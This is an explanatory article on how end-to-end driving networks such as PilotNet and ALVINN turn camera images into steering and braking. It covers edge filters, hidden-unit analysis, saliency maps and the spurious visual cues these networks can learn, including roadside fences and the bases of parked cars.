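# Edges and other visual features in learned driving models: what they respond to, how to find out, and how they fail

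## How a driving network gets from camera pixels to a steering command

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, into a steering command or a planned path. Engineers train it as a whole on recordings of driving, and in the simplest versions the recordings have no labels for lanes, kerbs or cars. Correct steering doesn't show which features of the image the model uses, because a fence or the edge of the grass often runs parallel to the lane markings. A network that followed the fence would steer just as well as one that followed the markings, until the fence no longer ran parallel to the lane.

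Something like this seems to have happened to the chipmaker NVIDIA at a trade show in Las Vegas in 2017. Its engineers had tuned a self-steering car for a closed course, using training data from that course. Shortly before the opening, the fencing and banners around the track changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, report that quick retraining with other lighting and other objects at the track's edge fixed the problem. The most likely explanation is that the network had steered partly by the fences. This is uncertain because the weather had also changed from rain to sunshine, which had already made the car drive worse, and the same retraining dealt with both changes.

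### Modular pipelines and end-to-end models

The older design, still common, is the modular pipeline, which engineers build from separate stages. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five: sensing, perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and control. Object categories first appear in the perception stage. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this stage as detecting and classifying objects, identifying where the car can drive, and estimating the positions and velocities of other road users. The planner works from a list with entries such as "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, walking left" and does not process pixels. If the car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can check whether the list contained a pedestrian.

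When a planner relies on a list of detected objects, perception errors can lead to planning errors. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light can result in a planned path into a collision. The planner also has no access to the rest of the image, because a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label for each object. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers often tune the perception stage for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

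An end-to-end model removes the handover, and with it the list. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) chose this design to avoid having to recognise lane markings, guard rails or other cars and write if-then rules about them. The car may well drive better as a result, but nothing in the training requires the network to represent a "pedestrian" or a "lane marking" internally, so an engineer who wants to know why the car braked has no list to inspect.

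The term "end-to-end" has since broadened. Guan and colleagues also apply it to models that contain internal maps or object lists, as long as training shapes these to improve the final plan. The label alone therefore doesn't establish whether a particular system contains object categories.

### Learning by imitation, and how to test the result

Engineers train most end-to-end models by imitation learning. They record what human drivers did in many situations and train the network to reproduce it. Each training example pairs an image with the human's steering at that moment. The network produces a steering command from the image, and a training program measures the difference between that command and the human's steering. The program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (the weights) to shrink the difference, and repeats the process over a very large number of images.

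A well-known weakness of this method is that small errors compound. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few images of a car about to leave it. After the network makes a small error, the next image differs slightly from those in its training, which makes its next output slightly worse. NVIDIA's team had this problem with a wheeled robot that followed a bicycle path well for a few tens of metres and then drifted off, even though they had already added training images that simulated a sideways shift. They suspected that the network could not recover when the robot pointed in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images with the matching corrections, the robot kept to the path.

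Whether a test can detect such drift depends on its type. An open-loop test only compares the model's output with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated car, which changes the next camera images. If a model points the car one degree too far to the right, an open-loop test still shows it images from the human's well-centred drive, so the error stays at one degree throughout the recording. In a closed-loop test at 20 metres a second, the car moves sideways by 35 centimetres every second and crosses the lane line in about three seconds unless the model corrects itself. Other traffic may also fail to react in an open-loop test. NVIDIA's guide to a current model, Alpamayo 2 Super, gives the example of a car that changes lanes during a replay, where the neighbouring vehicle may continue along its recorded track.

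A good open-loop score is also weak evidence that a model uses the camera images at all. Many models receive the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path (its ego status) along with the images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier findings that ego status alone can be enough to score well on open-loop benchmarks. A car that has been going straight at a steady speed will usually keep doing so.

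### How a filter finds an edge

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, or three values if the image is in colour. Take a single row that passes from dark asphalt to white paint:

40, 40, 200, 200

A filter is a small set of weights, for instance (−1, 0, 1). The network applies this one to three neighbouring pixels by multiplying each pixel's value by the matching weight and adding the results. For the first three pixels, 40, 40 and 200, this gives (−1 × 40) + (0 × 40) + (1 × 200) = 160. Moving the filter one pixel along gives −40 + 0 + 200, also 160, because the step still lies between the two outer pixels. Where all three pixels are the same, the result is 0, whether they are all 40 or all 200. The filter therefore responds to changes in brightness, not to how bright the road is. An edge is a place where brightness or colour changes sharply,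 so this filter is one of the simplest edge detectors.

The responses, written down in the positions where they arose, form a feature map. A layer of a network holds many filters, each with its own map, and the filters of the next layer run over those maps instead of over the pixels. That is how deeper layers come to respond to more than edges. Take a painted stripe: 40, 40, 200, 200, 40, 40. The filter above turns it into 160, 160, −160, −160, a rise followed by a fall. Now lay a second filter, (1, 0, −1), over those four responses. It gives 320 in both positions. On a lone edge, whose responses run 160, 160, 0, 0, the same second filter gives only 160. So the second layer responds twice as strongly to a narrow bright stripe as to a plain edge, and no weight in either layer refers to paint. A strip of sunlight between two shadows, with the same brightness values, would also give 320. (Real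 networks usually set negative responses to zero between layers, so they need separate filters for rising and falling edges and a deeper filter that combines the two maps. The arithmetic gets longer and the principle stays.)

The network learns its filter weights, such as −1, 0, 1, from recordings of human driving. The weights start as random numbers. For each one, the training program computes whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the steering closer to the human's, and shifts the weight that way. If edges help predict the steering, filters that respond to edges tend to emerge. Filters also tend to emerge for any other pattern that happens to accompany the right steering in the recordings, including useless ones.

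Newer models mostly use a transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a visual token. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier model in the same series, describes dividing an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 32 by 20 patches, each 14 pixels a side. The model then halves this grid in both directions, to 16 by 10, which leaves 160 tokens. In a step called attention, each token then takes in information from the others, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. An edge in one corner of the image can therefore influence a token that represents another corner. With six to ten cameras, there would be thousands of tokens at every time step, too many for driving in real time, so the model can also compress the images from all its cameras into a fixed set of 288 tokens. This compression makes it harder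 to tell which patch of which image a given token represents.

### PilotNet

NVIDIA's PilotNet is old and small, but it remains the best example to learn from because its makers described every part of it and later tried to find out what it responded to. In their 2016 paper, Bojarski and colleagues describe nine layers. The first normalises the pixel values by a fixed rule that doesn't change during training. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input. Three of these use 5 by 5 filters that move two pixels at a time, so each map has roughly half the width and height of the one before. The other two use 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. A single number in the fifth convolutional layer therefore depends on a 61 by 61 pixel patch of the input, which is large enough to hold a good piece of road edge. The last three layers are fully connected,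 meaning that every number depends on all the numbers in the layer before, and they reduce the result to one output. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters but 27 million connections, because the sliding filters use each parameter in about a hundred places on average.

The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The value is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, and a gentler one with a radius of 500 metres gives 0.002. The network outputs 1/r rather than r because r is infinite when the car drives straight, while 1/r is 0.

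The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller. But they note that the two jobs can't be cleanly separated when the system is trained as a whole, so an investigator cannot assume that perception ends at layer six, the last convolutional layer.

By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving, with most of the road data from New Jersey. For lane following, they kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten images a second, and over-represented curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. To keep the car from drifting, they added training images that simulated a car off the lane's centre or at an angle to the road. Two extra cameras, left and right of the central one, supplied real off-centre views, and software warped the images to simulate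 the positions in between. For each altered image, they changed the target to the steering that would correct the car's position and angle within two seconds. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 the team did not consider this a major problem for training, but by 2020 Bojarski and colleagues were warning that the distortions carry information about the shift, and that a network could learn to steer by them instead of by the road.

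Before it went on the road, the network drove in a closed-loop simulator that warped each frame of recorded video to match where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane's centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. On the road, the car steered itself about 98% of the time in a typical drive from the office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. It also drove 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention.

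These are real achievements for a network of that size, but the figures need qualifying. The 98% excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another, and the car's adaptive cruise control handled the speed, so PilotNet's results concern only steering within a lane. Bojarski and colleagues later reported that the early system averaged about 10 kilometres between interventions on the parkway. If interventions came at random at that rate, about one 10-mile drive in five would have none. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the system still needed "major improvements" before it could do without a human. The paper also presents a method for marking the image regions that most influence the steering.

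By 2020 the average on highways was about 500 kilometres, with a different network and a different output. A steering angle alone does not determine a car's path, which also depends on the vehicle and on the slope and surface of the road, and it does not indicate where the car will be in three seconds. The later PilotNet therefore outputs a planned path, which a separate controller follows. Its training also changed. Human labellers marked the edges of the lane, and the centre line between them became the target. The claim that the network was trained without lane labels is therefore true of the 2016 and 2017 PilotNet but not of the later version.

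Today's systems are still trained from sensor input to driving output, but most of the rest has changed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, feeds camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into one encoder and camera images into a vision-language model, a network that handles pictures and text together. A decoder turns the output of both into planned paths. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that training signals run through the whole model but that it also produces explicit objects, which makes it a hybrid. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. At comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance systems, Goff, Hogan and colleagues stay closer to PilotNet's idea in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), training a single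 network to imitate human driving. Research models rely heavily on language models. The model in *nuReasoning* (2026) takes input from eight cameras and builds on a language model of the Qwen family, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super accepts up to seven cameras and has 34 billion parameters, about 136,000 times as many as PilotNet. AutoVLA, one of three models compared in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), receives four frames from each of three cameras and returns ten points along a path for the next five seconds. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration as text, so some of the information it uses may not come from the images.

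## How a visual feature leads to steering or braking without an object category

PilotNet has 250,000 weights, too many for anyone to follow one by one. An older network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), had about 4,000, few enough for a person to trace the whole path from pixels to steering. Dean Pomerleau developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab, and later steered a second vehicle for 21.2 miles along a public highway.

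### ALVINN's three layers

ALVINN works from a very coarse image. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes how software divides a camera image of 480 by 512 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16 and averages a small sample of pixels from each block. The software then rescales the resulting 960 values (30 by 32) to run from −1 for the darkest to +1 for the brightest. With a colour camera, an earlier step emphasises blue, because pavement is bluer than grass or dirt, and this also removes most shadows. Pomerleau designed that step by hand. A network given the raw colours learned a similar weighting (positive for blue, negative for red and green), but took six times as long to train.

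The 960 values feed a middle layer of four "hidden" units, or five in some versions. Each hidden unit multiplies every input value by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to +1. It then passes this number through another set of weights to 30 output units, which stand for 30 steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Since a hidden unit has one incoming weight per pixel, an investigator can print its weights as a 30 by 32 picture, with positive weights in white and negative ones in black. The picture shows which pattern of light and dark produces the unit's highest output. In PilotNet this works only for the first layer of filters, because deeper filters take feature maps as input instead of pixels.

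ALVINN learned by imitation while a person drove for about five minutes. The training target was a small hill of activity across the outputs, centred on the human's steering direction:

target for output *i* = exp(−*dᵢ*² / 10)

Here *dᵢ* is the distance between output *i* and the correct direction, in units of output spacing. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gives the example of a direction halfway between two outputs. Those two have targets of 0.98, and the targets on either side fall to 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13. To turn the network's outputs into one steering direction, the software finds the most active output and takes the centre of mass of the hill of activation around it. The thesis version instead slides a curve with the same shape as the training targets along the outputs until it fits best, and uses the position of its peak.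 Both methods can give directions between two outputs.

Pomerleau trained networks with three kinds of output on the same 100 images and tested them on 66 images from another stretch of the same road. With the hill, the average steering error was 0.00297 per metre (in units of 1/r, as for PilotNet). The error was 34% higher when the target activated only the nearest output unit, and 59% higher when one output unit had to express the whole range from left to right. With one output unit, as in PilotNet, evidence for a sharp left and evidence for a sharp right can cancel out, and the network then steers straight ahead. With 30 units, the output can represent both options, and the software can pick one.

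### From a bright region on the left to a left turn

One hidden unit in a network that Pomerleau trained on a single-lane road of constant width has positive input weights in the shape of a road, a trapezoid on the left of the image. When the van drifts to the right, the road appears further to the left in the image, so its bright pixels fall on the positive weights and the unit's value rises towards +1. The unit has positive weights to the outputs for a sharp left turn, which it raises, and negative weights to the outputs for slight left and sharp right, which it lowers. The van then steers back to the middle of the road.

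Pomerleau found that this description was too simple. Some weights in the middle of the trapezoid are negative, so the unit depends more on the road's borders than on its interior. Pomerleau interpreted this as a mixture of two classical techniques, region finding and edge detection. The unit also responds weakly to a road slightly right of centre, and then weakly raises the outputs for a slight right turn. Another unit showed the same behaviour strongly. It responded to a road on either side of the centre and raised the outputs for a slight turn in both directions, so it is useful only if other units suppress the wrong turn.

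A unit with a road-shaped picture groups images by the steering they require, not by the category "road", although Pomerleau calls such units filters for roads. A road in the centre of the image that heads left requires the same turn as a road on the left that heads straight, and the unit responds similarly to both. The unit also depends on the road being bright. In snow, the road became darker than its surroundings in the preprocessed image, and a network trained without snow couldn't drive there. A driver who recognises roads as a category would have much less trouble with this change.

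### A version small enough to work by hand

Suppose the image is a single row of six pixels, where road is 1 and everything else is 0. Three hidden detectors, L, C and R, average the left, middle and right pairs of pixels. Five outputs stand for the steering positions −2 (sharp left), −1, 0 (straight), +1 and +2 (sharp right). This version leaves out the squashing step to keep the arithmetic short. The top three rows of the table give hand-picked weights, which in a real network would be set by training on human steering.

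| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from L | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weights from C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weights from R | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs, road at 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Outputs, road at 0.2, 1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Outputs, fork at 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the road is on the second and third pixels, L and C are both 0.5. The output for slight left is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Counting negative outputs as zero, the centre of mass is (−2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.5) / 1.75 = −1, a slight left turn. If the road moves a fifth of a pixel further left, L becomes 0.6 and C becomes 0.4, and the centre of mass moves to −1.11. The three detectors together therefore produce finely graded steering, although none of them measures the road's position precisely.

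At a fork, L and R are both 1, and the outputs form two equal hills with a gap at straight ahead. Averaging over all five outputs would give 0 and steer the car between the two roads. Choosing one hill avoids that, but the choice may flip from one image to the next. *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's paper on the first version of the network, reports this behaviour at real forks, where the steering often oscillated between the two branches.

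### How the detectors differed from road to road

The detectors that ALVINN learned depended on the roads Pomerleau trained it on. On single-lane roads of constant width, most hidden units responded to the shape of the whole road, each at one to three positions. In the first version, which was trained on simulated images of roads with varying widths, a typical unit responded only to the road's left edge. It raised a wide range of steering outputs, because the correct direction also depends on the position of the right edge, which other units had to detect. For a lined two-lane highway, Pomerleau's pictures of the weights show diagonal bands that match the yellow centre line and the white line on the right.

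The same design also learned to follow two wheel ruts with grass between them. It learned to drive alongside a railway after Pomerleau turned the camera towards the rails because the road was too poorly defined. No one had to program a rail detector, but because ALVINN learned its own cues, it sometimes relied on misleading ones, such as a ditch.

### Measuring what a hidden unit contributes

Weight pictures can suggest what a unit responds to, but many are hard to interpret, and they don't show how the units work together. Pomerleau therefore developed hidden unit sensitivity analysis, described in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993). It starts with images in which the road's position and orientation vary step by step. For each image, the investigator multiplies the hidden unit's value by its weight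 to the output that would be correct for that image. The product is the unit's contribution to the correct answer.

In one network, a unit that looked like a simple left-turn detector also helped on straight roads. On those roads, its activation and its weights to the straight-ahead outputs were both negative, so it increased those outputs. For example, an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 contribute +0.4. This was not obvious from the picture of the weights alone.

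Pomerleau also analyzed a whole network with four hidden units. Two of them produced nearly all of the increase in the correct output, while the other two lowered it for almost every road position. When he repeated the calculation for a wrong output, 15 places away from the correct one, he found that the second pair supplied much of the suppression that kept the van from steering in the wrong direction. An investigator who had measured only contributions to the correct output might have removed these two units as useless.

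The procedure can also expose gaps in training. Pomerleau trained one network on only straight stretches and right turns, without the shifted and rotated images. Pictures of its weights looked normal, but the analysis showed that the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

The main limitation of this analysis is that the investigator has to choose what to vary. Road position and orientation are natural choices for a network that follows roads, but if the test images are shifted copies of real ones, a fence or ditch beside the road shifts with it. The analysis then gives the same result whether the unit responds to the road, the fence or the ditch.

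### A planner from 2026

Modern planners no longer have one weight per pixel, but they get from feature to action in a broadly similar way. The Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer, which Gagvani and colleagues built for their 2026 study, uses one front camera. A vision transformer turns each image into a 32-by-32 grid of visual tokens, each a list of 384 numbers. The planner is organised around one more token, the query, which at the start contains only the car's motion over the past four seconds and the route instruction (straight, left or right).

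The query then passes through four transformer blocks. In each, attention mixes information from the visual tokens into the query, weighting each token by how well it matches the query. The weights add up to one, so if they were all equal, each token would contribute about 0.1%. A token that matches well, perhaps one that covers a traffic light, can contribute far more. After the fourth block, the query's 384 numbers combine evidence from the image with the car's motion and route.

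A small network produces 50 proposals from the query. Each consists of 20 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a turning rate for every quarter of a second, which simple equations of motion convert into a five-second path. Braking at this stage is a negative acceleration. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and slows by 4 metres per second every second stops after ten steps, having covered 13.75 metres in the model's arithmetic. A separate scoring network estimates the average distance between each path and the one a human would have driven, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest estimate. The car brakes if a change in the image makes the stopping path score better than the path that carries on.

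During training, only the five proposals closest to the human's path count towards the error for path generation. This lets the other 45 stay different, so the planner doesn't have to average a path left of an obstacle and a path right of it into one that hits it. ALVINN's hill of outputs gives similar protection against this averaging.

Gagvani and colleagues used no object labels in this training, but the system still relied on knowledge from outside it. They used a pretrained image encoder and kept it fixed. They also trained the system to estimate depth, using target values from another pretrained model. The encoder may already produce different tokens for a pedestrian and a post, in which case the planner could use the distinction without receiving a label for it.

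### Braking by image growth

To brake in time, a driver needs to know how soon the car will reach whatever is ahead. Image growth can supply this without the object's identity, size or distance. Let an object of width *W* be at distance *Z*, with the gap closing at speed *v*. As long as the angle it fills is small, that angle is approximately

θ = *W* / *Z*

and it grows at the rate

θ̇ = *W* × *v* / *Z*²

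Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels out the width and gives θ / θ̇ = *Z* / *v*, the time to contact at the current speed.

A car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres ahead spans an angle of 1.8 / 40 = 0.045 radians in the camera's view. If the gap closes at 10 metres a second, the angle grows by 1.8 × 10 / 1,600 = 0.01125 radians a second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives the time to collision, 0.045 / 0.01125 = 4 seconds. A lorry 2.5 metres wide at the same distance and closing speed spans 0.0625 radians and grows by 0.015625 radians a second, which also gives 4 seconds. The calculation needs only the object's two outer edges and the speed at which they move apart in the image.

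*The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* traces the idea to the psychologist David Lee. He argued that a driver behind a car that suddenly brakes can control their own brakes without knowing distance or speed. The driver can also tell from the change in time to contact whether they are braking hard enough. According to *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, if a driver brakes at a constant rate and stops exactly at the target, the time to contact falls by half a second every second. This is because the remaining distance is *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is the closing speed and *a* is the deceleration. Dividing by *v* gives a time to contact of *v* / 2*a*, and since *v* falls by *a* every second, the time to contact falls by half a second. In the example above, the right deceleration is 1.25 metres per second squared. After two seconds of braking at that rate, the car is 22.5 metres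 away, the closing speed is 7.5 metres a second, and the time to contact has fallen from 4 seconds to 3.

The growth is hard to measure accurately. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, the car in the example is 45 pixels wide and grows by only about 1.1 pixels in a tenth of a second. An error of half a pixel in that growth would put the time to contact anywhere between 2.8 and 7.2 seconds. Camera rotation causes another problem. *MobileNeTTT* (Boretti, Bich and colleagues, 2026) studied a closely related quantity on a mobile robot and found that even a modest turn of the camera can distort it badly. Its network avoids measuring image growth by estimating depth and dividing it by the robot's speed.

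No published study seems to have shown that a trained driving model uses image growth to decide when to brake. ALVINN and the trajectory scorer couldn't, because each receives one image at a time and growth can only be measured across several. A model such as AutoVLA receives four frames from each camera, so it has the information it would need, but this doesn't show that it uses it. In *NOVA* (2026), a search for formulas that reproduce human driving selected the inverse of time to collision as the first term for lane changes in both directions. A network that imitates people would therefore benefit from estimating this quantity, but it could do so from distance and speed just as well as from image growth.

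Designers can build in a response to approaching objects. *A Visual Neural Network for Robust Collision Perception in Vehicle Driving Scenarios* (2019) tested a model of a locust neuron that responds this way, partly on dashboard-camera video. In artificial scenes, the model responded more strongly to approaching shapes than to shapes that receded or moved sideways. Its response also grew with the contrast between object and background, which suggests that it would do worst with low-contrast objects, such as a grey car in fog.

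### Distance from the edge where an object meets the road

There is better evidence for a different cue, though it comes from a network that estimates depth and doesn't drive. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, examined MonoDepth, which estimates the distance of everything in one road image. They considered two ways in which it might do this. It could recognise a car and infer the distance from its apparent size, which requires knowing how large cars are. Or it could use the height in the image at which an object touches the ground. On a flat road, the distance is

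*Z* = *f* × *Y* / *y*

where *f* is the focal length, *Y* the height of the camera above the road and *y* the number of pixels between the horizon and the point of contact. A camera 1.5 metres high with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would place an object that meets the road 37.5 pixels below the horizon at 40 metres, whatever the object is.

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into road images and varied their size and position separately to find out which cue MonoDepth used to estimate distance. MonoDepth still estimated the distance when only the position changed, with a slight overestimate and more scatter, but its estimate stayed the same when only the size changed. It therefore relied mainly on position, specifically on a strong edge where the object meets the ground.

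A weakness of this cue is that it depends on the camera's angle, which changes whenever the car brakes or crosses a bump. In the example above, a tilt of one degree up or down moves the image by about 17 pixels. MonoDepth corrected for only 60 to 70% of this shift. If the remaining third goes into the distance estimate, an object at 40 metres could appear to be at about 34 or 48 metres.

### Occupancy prediction

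A planner can also avoid unclassified objects if a network predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Engineers divide the space into small cells and train the network to estimate whether each one is occupied. Lidar can provide many of the training labels, because a laser pulse that returns from a cell must have hit something there. The planner then rejects or penalises paths that pass through occupied cells.

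Suppose a mattress 2 metres long, 1.5 metres wide and 30 centimetres thick lies on the road. An object detector without a class for mattresses may report nothing. An occupancy grid with half-metre cells can mark about twelve of them as full, and the planner can steer round them. But the grid doesn't show what the object is. It could be a concrete slab, which is worth an emergency stop, or an empty cardboard box, which may not be worth swerving into another lane to avoid. The lidar also cannot directly measure whether cells hidden behind a lorry are full.

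Many occupancy networks also predict what fills each cell, such as road, vehicle or vegetation, so the word "occupancy" doesn't mean that a system has no categories. And a correct grid doesn't show that the planner used it. Gagvani and colleagues make the general point that such outputs give clues to what a model can extract from a scene but don't identify the internal features that produced the path.

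### With or without categories

The best argument for doing without categories is that no list of objects is complete. In an early example, Pomerleau trained an ALVINN network on images from a laser rangefinder while a person steered round trees and rubbish bins, and after about five minutes the network could steer round them too. Trees and bins both appeared in the images as patches closer than their surroundings, and the difference between them didn't matter for steering. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau combined a laser network of this kind with one that followed the road. A simple rule gave the road follower control unless the laser network output a sharp turn. Categories can also do harm when they are unstable, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car's software kept reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle across the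 road.

However, removing the labels doesn't guarantee that a network will handle unfamiliar objects. MonoDepth's rule about the point of contact applies in principle to anything that stands on the road, but when van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into the images, the network's depth map showed flat road in their place. Unlike a laser rangefinder, which measures distance directly, a camera network infers it from learned patterns, and an object that never appeared in training may lack those patterns.

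Categories are most useful where the right action depends on what will happen next. A stationary pedestrian and a post at the kerb may fill the same grid cells. But a pedestrian who stands a metre from the car's path and starts walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second will be in it after two thirds of a second. At 10 metres a second, the car covers almost 7 metres in that time. Neither image growth nor a grid that shows only the present gives any warning before the person moves. To slow down beforehand for people but not for posts, a planner needs something in the image that distinguishes them.

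Traffic rules pose a similar problem. A stop sign is rarely in the car's way, and drivers brake for its shape only because of what it means. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus letting children off but not for a parked one, although both occupy the same space. Pomerleau accepted a version of this limit for ALVINN, whose networks were good at following roads and avoiding obstacles but could not determine that the car should turn left at a junction to reach a destination. For that he added a map whose entries had explicit types, such as road, obstacle and mailbox.

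A network can learn a feature that works much like "pedestrian" or "red light" without explicit labels, because human drivers respond to both. In one example from Gagvani and colleagues, the trajectory scorer planned a stop after an edit turned a green light red, although its own training included no labels for traffic lights. Its test results don't settle whether explicit labels are needed. On a measure based on human ratings, it scored higher than two comparison planners in scenes with pedestrians (7.98 against 7.78 for both), but lower in scenes with cyclists (7.57 against 7.61 and 7.64) or with vehicles cutting in (7.72 against 7.82 and 7.87). These differences are small, and the planners differ in more than their use of labels.

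The most defensible design probably treats any occupied space as an obstacle, even when the system cannot identify the object there, and uses object categories where they help to predict movement or apply a rule.

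## Which edges and outlines driving networks have been found to use

ALVINN learned different cues for different roads. Most published examples of cues used by larger networks come from PilotNet. The evidence for most of these examples is a few pictures, so they are best treated as candidates to test on another model.

### PilotNet's salient regions

In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues published saliency maps for a few road scenes. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that, according to some method, most affect the network's output. The table lists the main regions these maps marked, each with a rival explanation that the map alone can't rule out.

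| Marked region | Scene | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dashed and solid lane lines | Street with traffic and a crosswalk | Any narrow bright strip that runs along the road |
| Bases of cars | The same street | The dark shadow under each car |
| Parked cars | Street without lane lines | The kerb beside them |
| Grass | Edge of a road | The colour or texture of the grass, not its boundary |
| Partly hidden construction vehicle | Right-hand side of a road | Any large shape at the roadside |

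Bojarski and colleagues also mention bushes that line the edge of the road.

Parked cars can work as a road edge because drivers pass them at a fairly constant distance, so the line of their lower edges runs parallel to the correct path. The cue would fail at a gap in the row, where the nearest edge shifts a car's width to the side. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a PilotNet-type network on a 450-metre street with parked cars and no lane markings, so the network can't be steering by lane paint there.

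As far as Bojarski and colleagues know, the training data contained no construction vehicle like the one in the picture. They conclude that PilotNet learned to recognise unusual types of vehicle. A simpler explanation is that the vehicle had strong edges and stood where parked cars often stand, in which case the network would not have needed a category for it.

The maps did not mark a nearly horizontal crosswalk line, which makes sense for a network that only steers. If the car moves 30 centimetres to the right, a lane line changes its position and slope in the image, but a line straight across the road looks the same except at its ends. It therefore carries almost no information about the car's position in the lane. Such lines may matter a great deal for a network that also brakes, because stop lines run across the road too, so PilotNet's result is no reason to assume that a braking model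 ignores crosswalks.

In their 2020 paper, Bojarski and colleagues show four maps: grass beside a narrow road, the lower parts of parked cars, a junction with an ignored crosswalk, and a front loader opposite a kerb. Apart from the kerb, the cues are the same as in their earlier paper and the scenes are very similar, possibly the same photographs, so the 2020 paper only weakly confirms the earlier one.

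The cues a network can use also depend on the image it receives. For some versions of PilotNet, software cut off everything above the horizon and shrank the rest to 209 by 65 pixels, or about 3.9 pixels per degree horizontally. At that resolution, a lane line 15 centimetres wide is about one pixel wide at 30 metres and narrower beyond that. Exit ramps were barely visible, and the planned path sometimes swerved just before them. When the team gave distant parts of the road more pixels, the average distance between failures in simulation rose by about 50%. A feature that is obvious in the original photograph may be missing from the network's input, so investigators should look at the input itself.

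Cropping out the sky can also remove misleading cues. PilotNet's predecessor DAVE, a robot car 50 centimetres long, seemed to drive towards the sun whenever it was low on the horizon.

### An unpaved road and a forest

PilotNet's saliency maps combine all five convolutional layers. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had shown feature maps from only the first two, for one image of an unpaved road and one of a forest. The maps for the road clearly showed its outline, while those for the forest seemed to contain mostly noise. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to detect the outlines of roads, with human steering as its only training signal.

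The two images are weak evidence for this. A road through open ground has two long boundaries and few other edges, while a forest has many short edges in all directions, so an untrained, hand-written filter such as (−1, 0, 1) would also outline the road and produce clutter in the forest. One could test whether training made the difference by running the same images through a network with random weights, but Bojarski and colleagues report no such comparison. Their example does show that the road's outline is available to later layers, but not whether those layers use it.

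### How training changes the cues

In *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018) trained a network similar in design to PilotNet on more than 200 hours of driving in the Paris region, using one very wide-angle camera in the car's bumper. Saliency maps highlighted road markings and road borders. After further training on a test track where traffic cones marked a detour, the maps also highlighted the cones. The car then drove more than 50 laps without a human taking over, but on ordinary roads in simulation the network needed about twice as many corrections as before.

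The further training seems to have taught the network to use the cones, but Toromanoff and colleagues show no map of the same cones from before that training, so the network may already have responded to them. The successful laps don't prove that it learned to use the cones, because other objects around a track can predict the same turns, as the fences in Las Vegas may have done. The evidence about lane lines is better. The team covered them in the track's two sharp bends, so the network must have used something else there.

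Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020), in *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, trained three networks of the same small design, with about 14,000 weights each, in a simulator. They then examined the feature maps for one training image per network:

- The network for driving round a race track responded mainly to the road's boundaries and moderately to lane markings.
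- The network for keeping to a lane on a winding mountain road responded clearly to solid lane lines and weakly to the dashed line between the lanes.
- The network for avoiding cones on the race track responded very strongly to the cones and mildly to lane markings.

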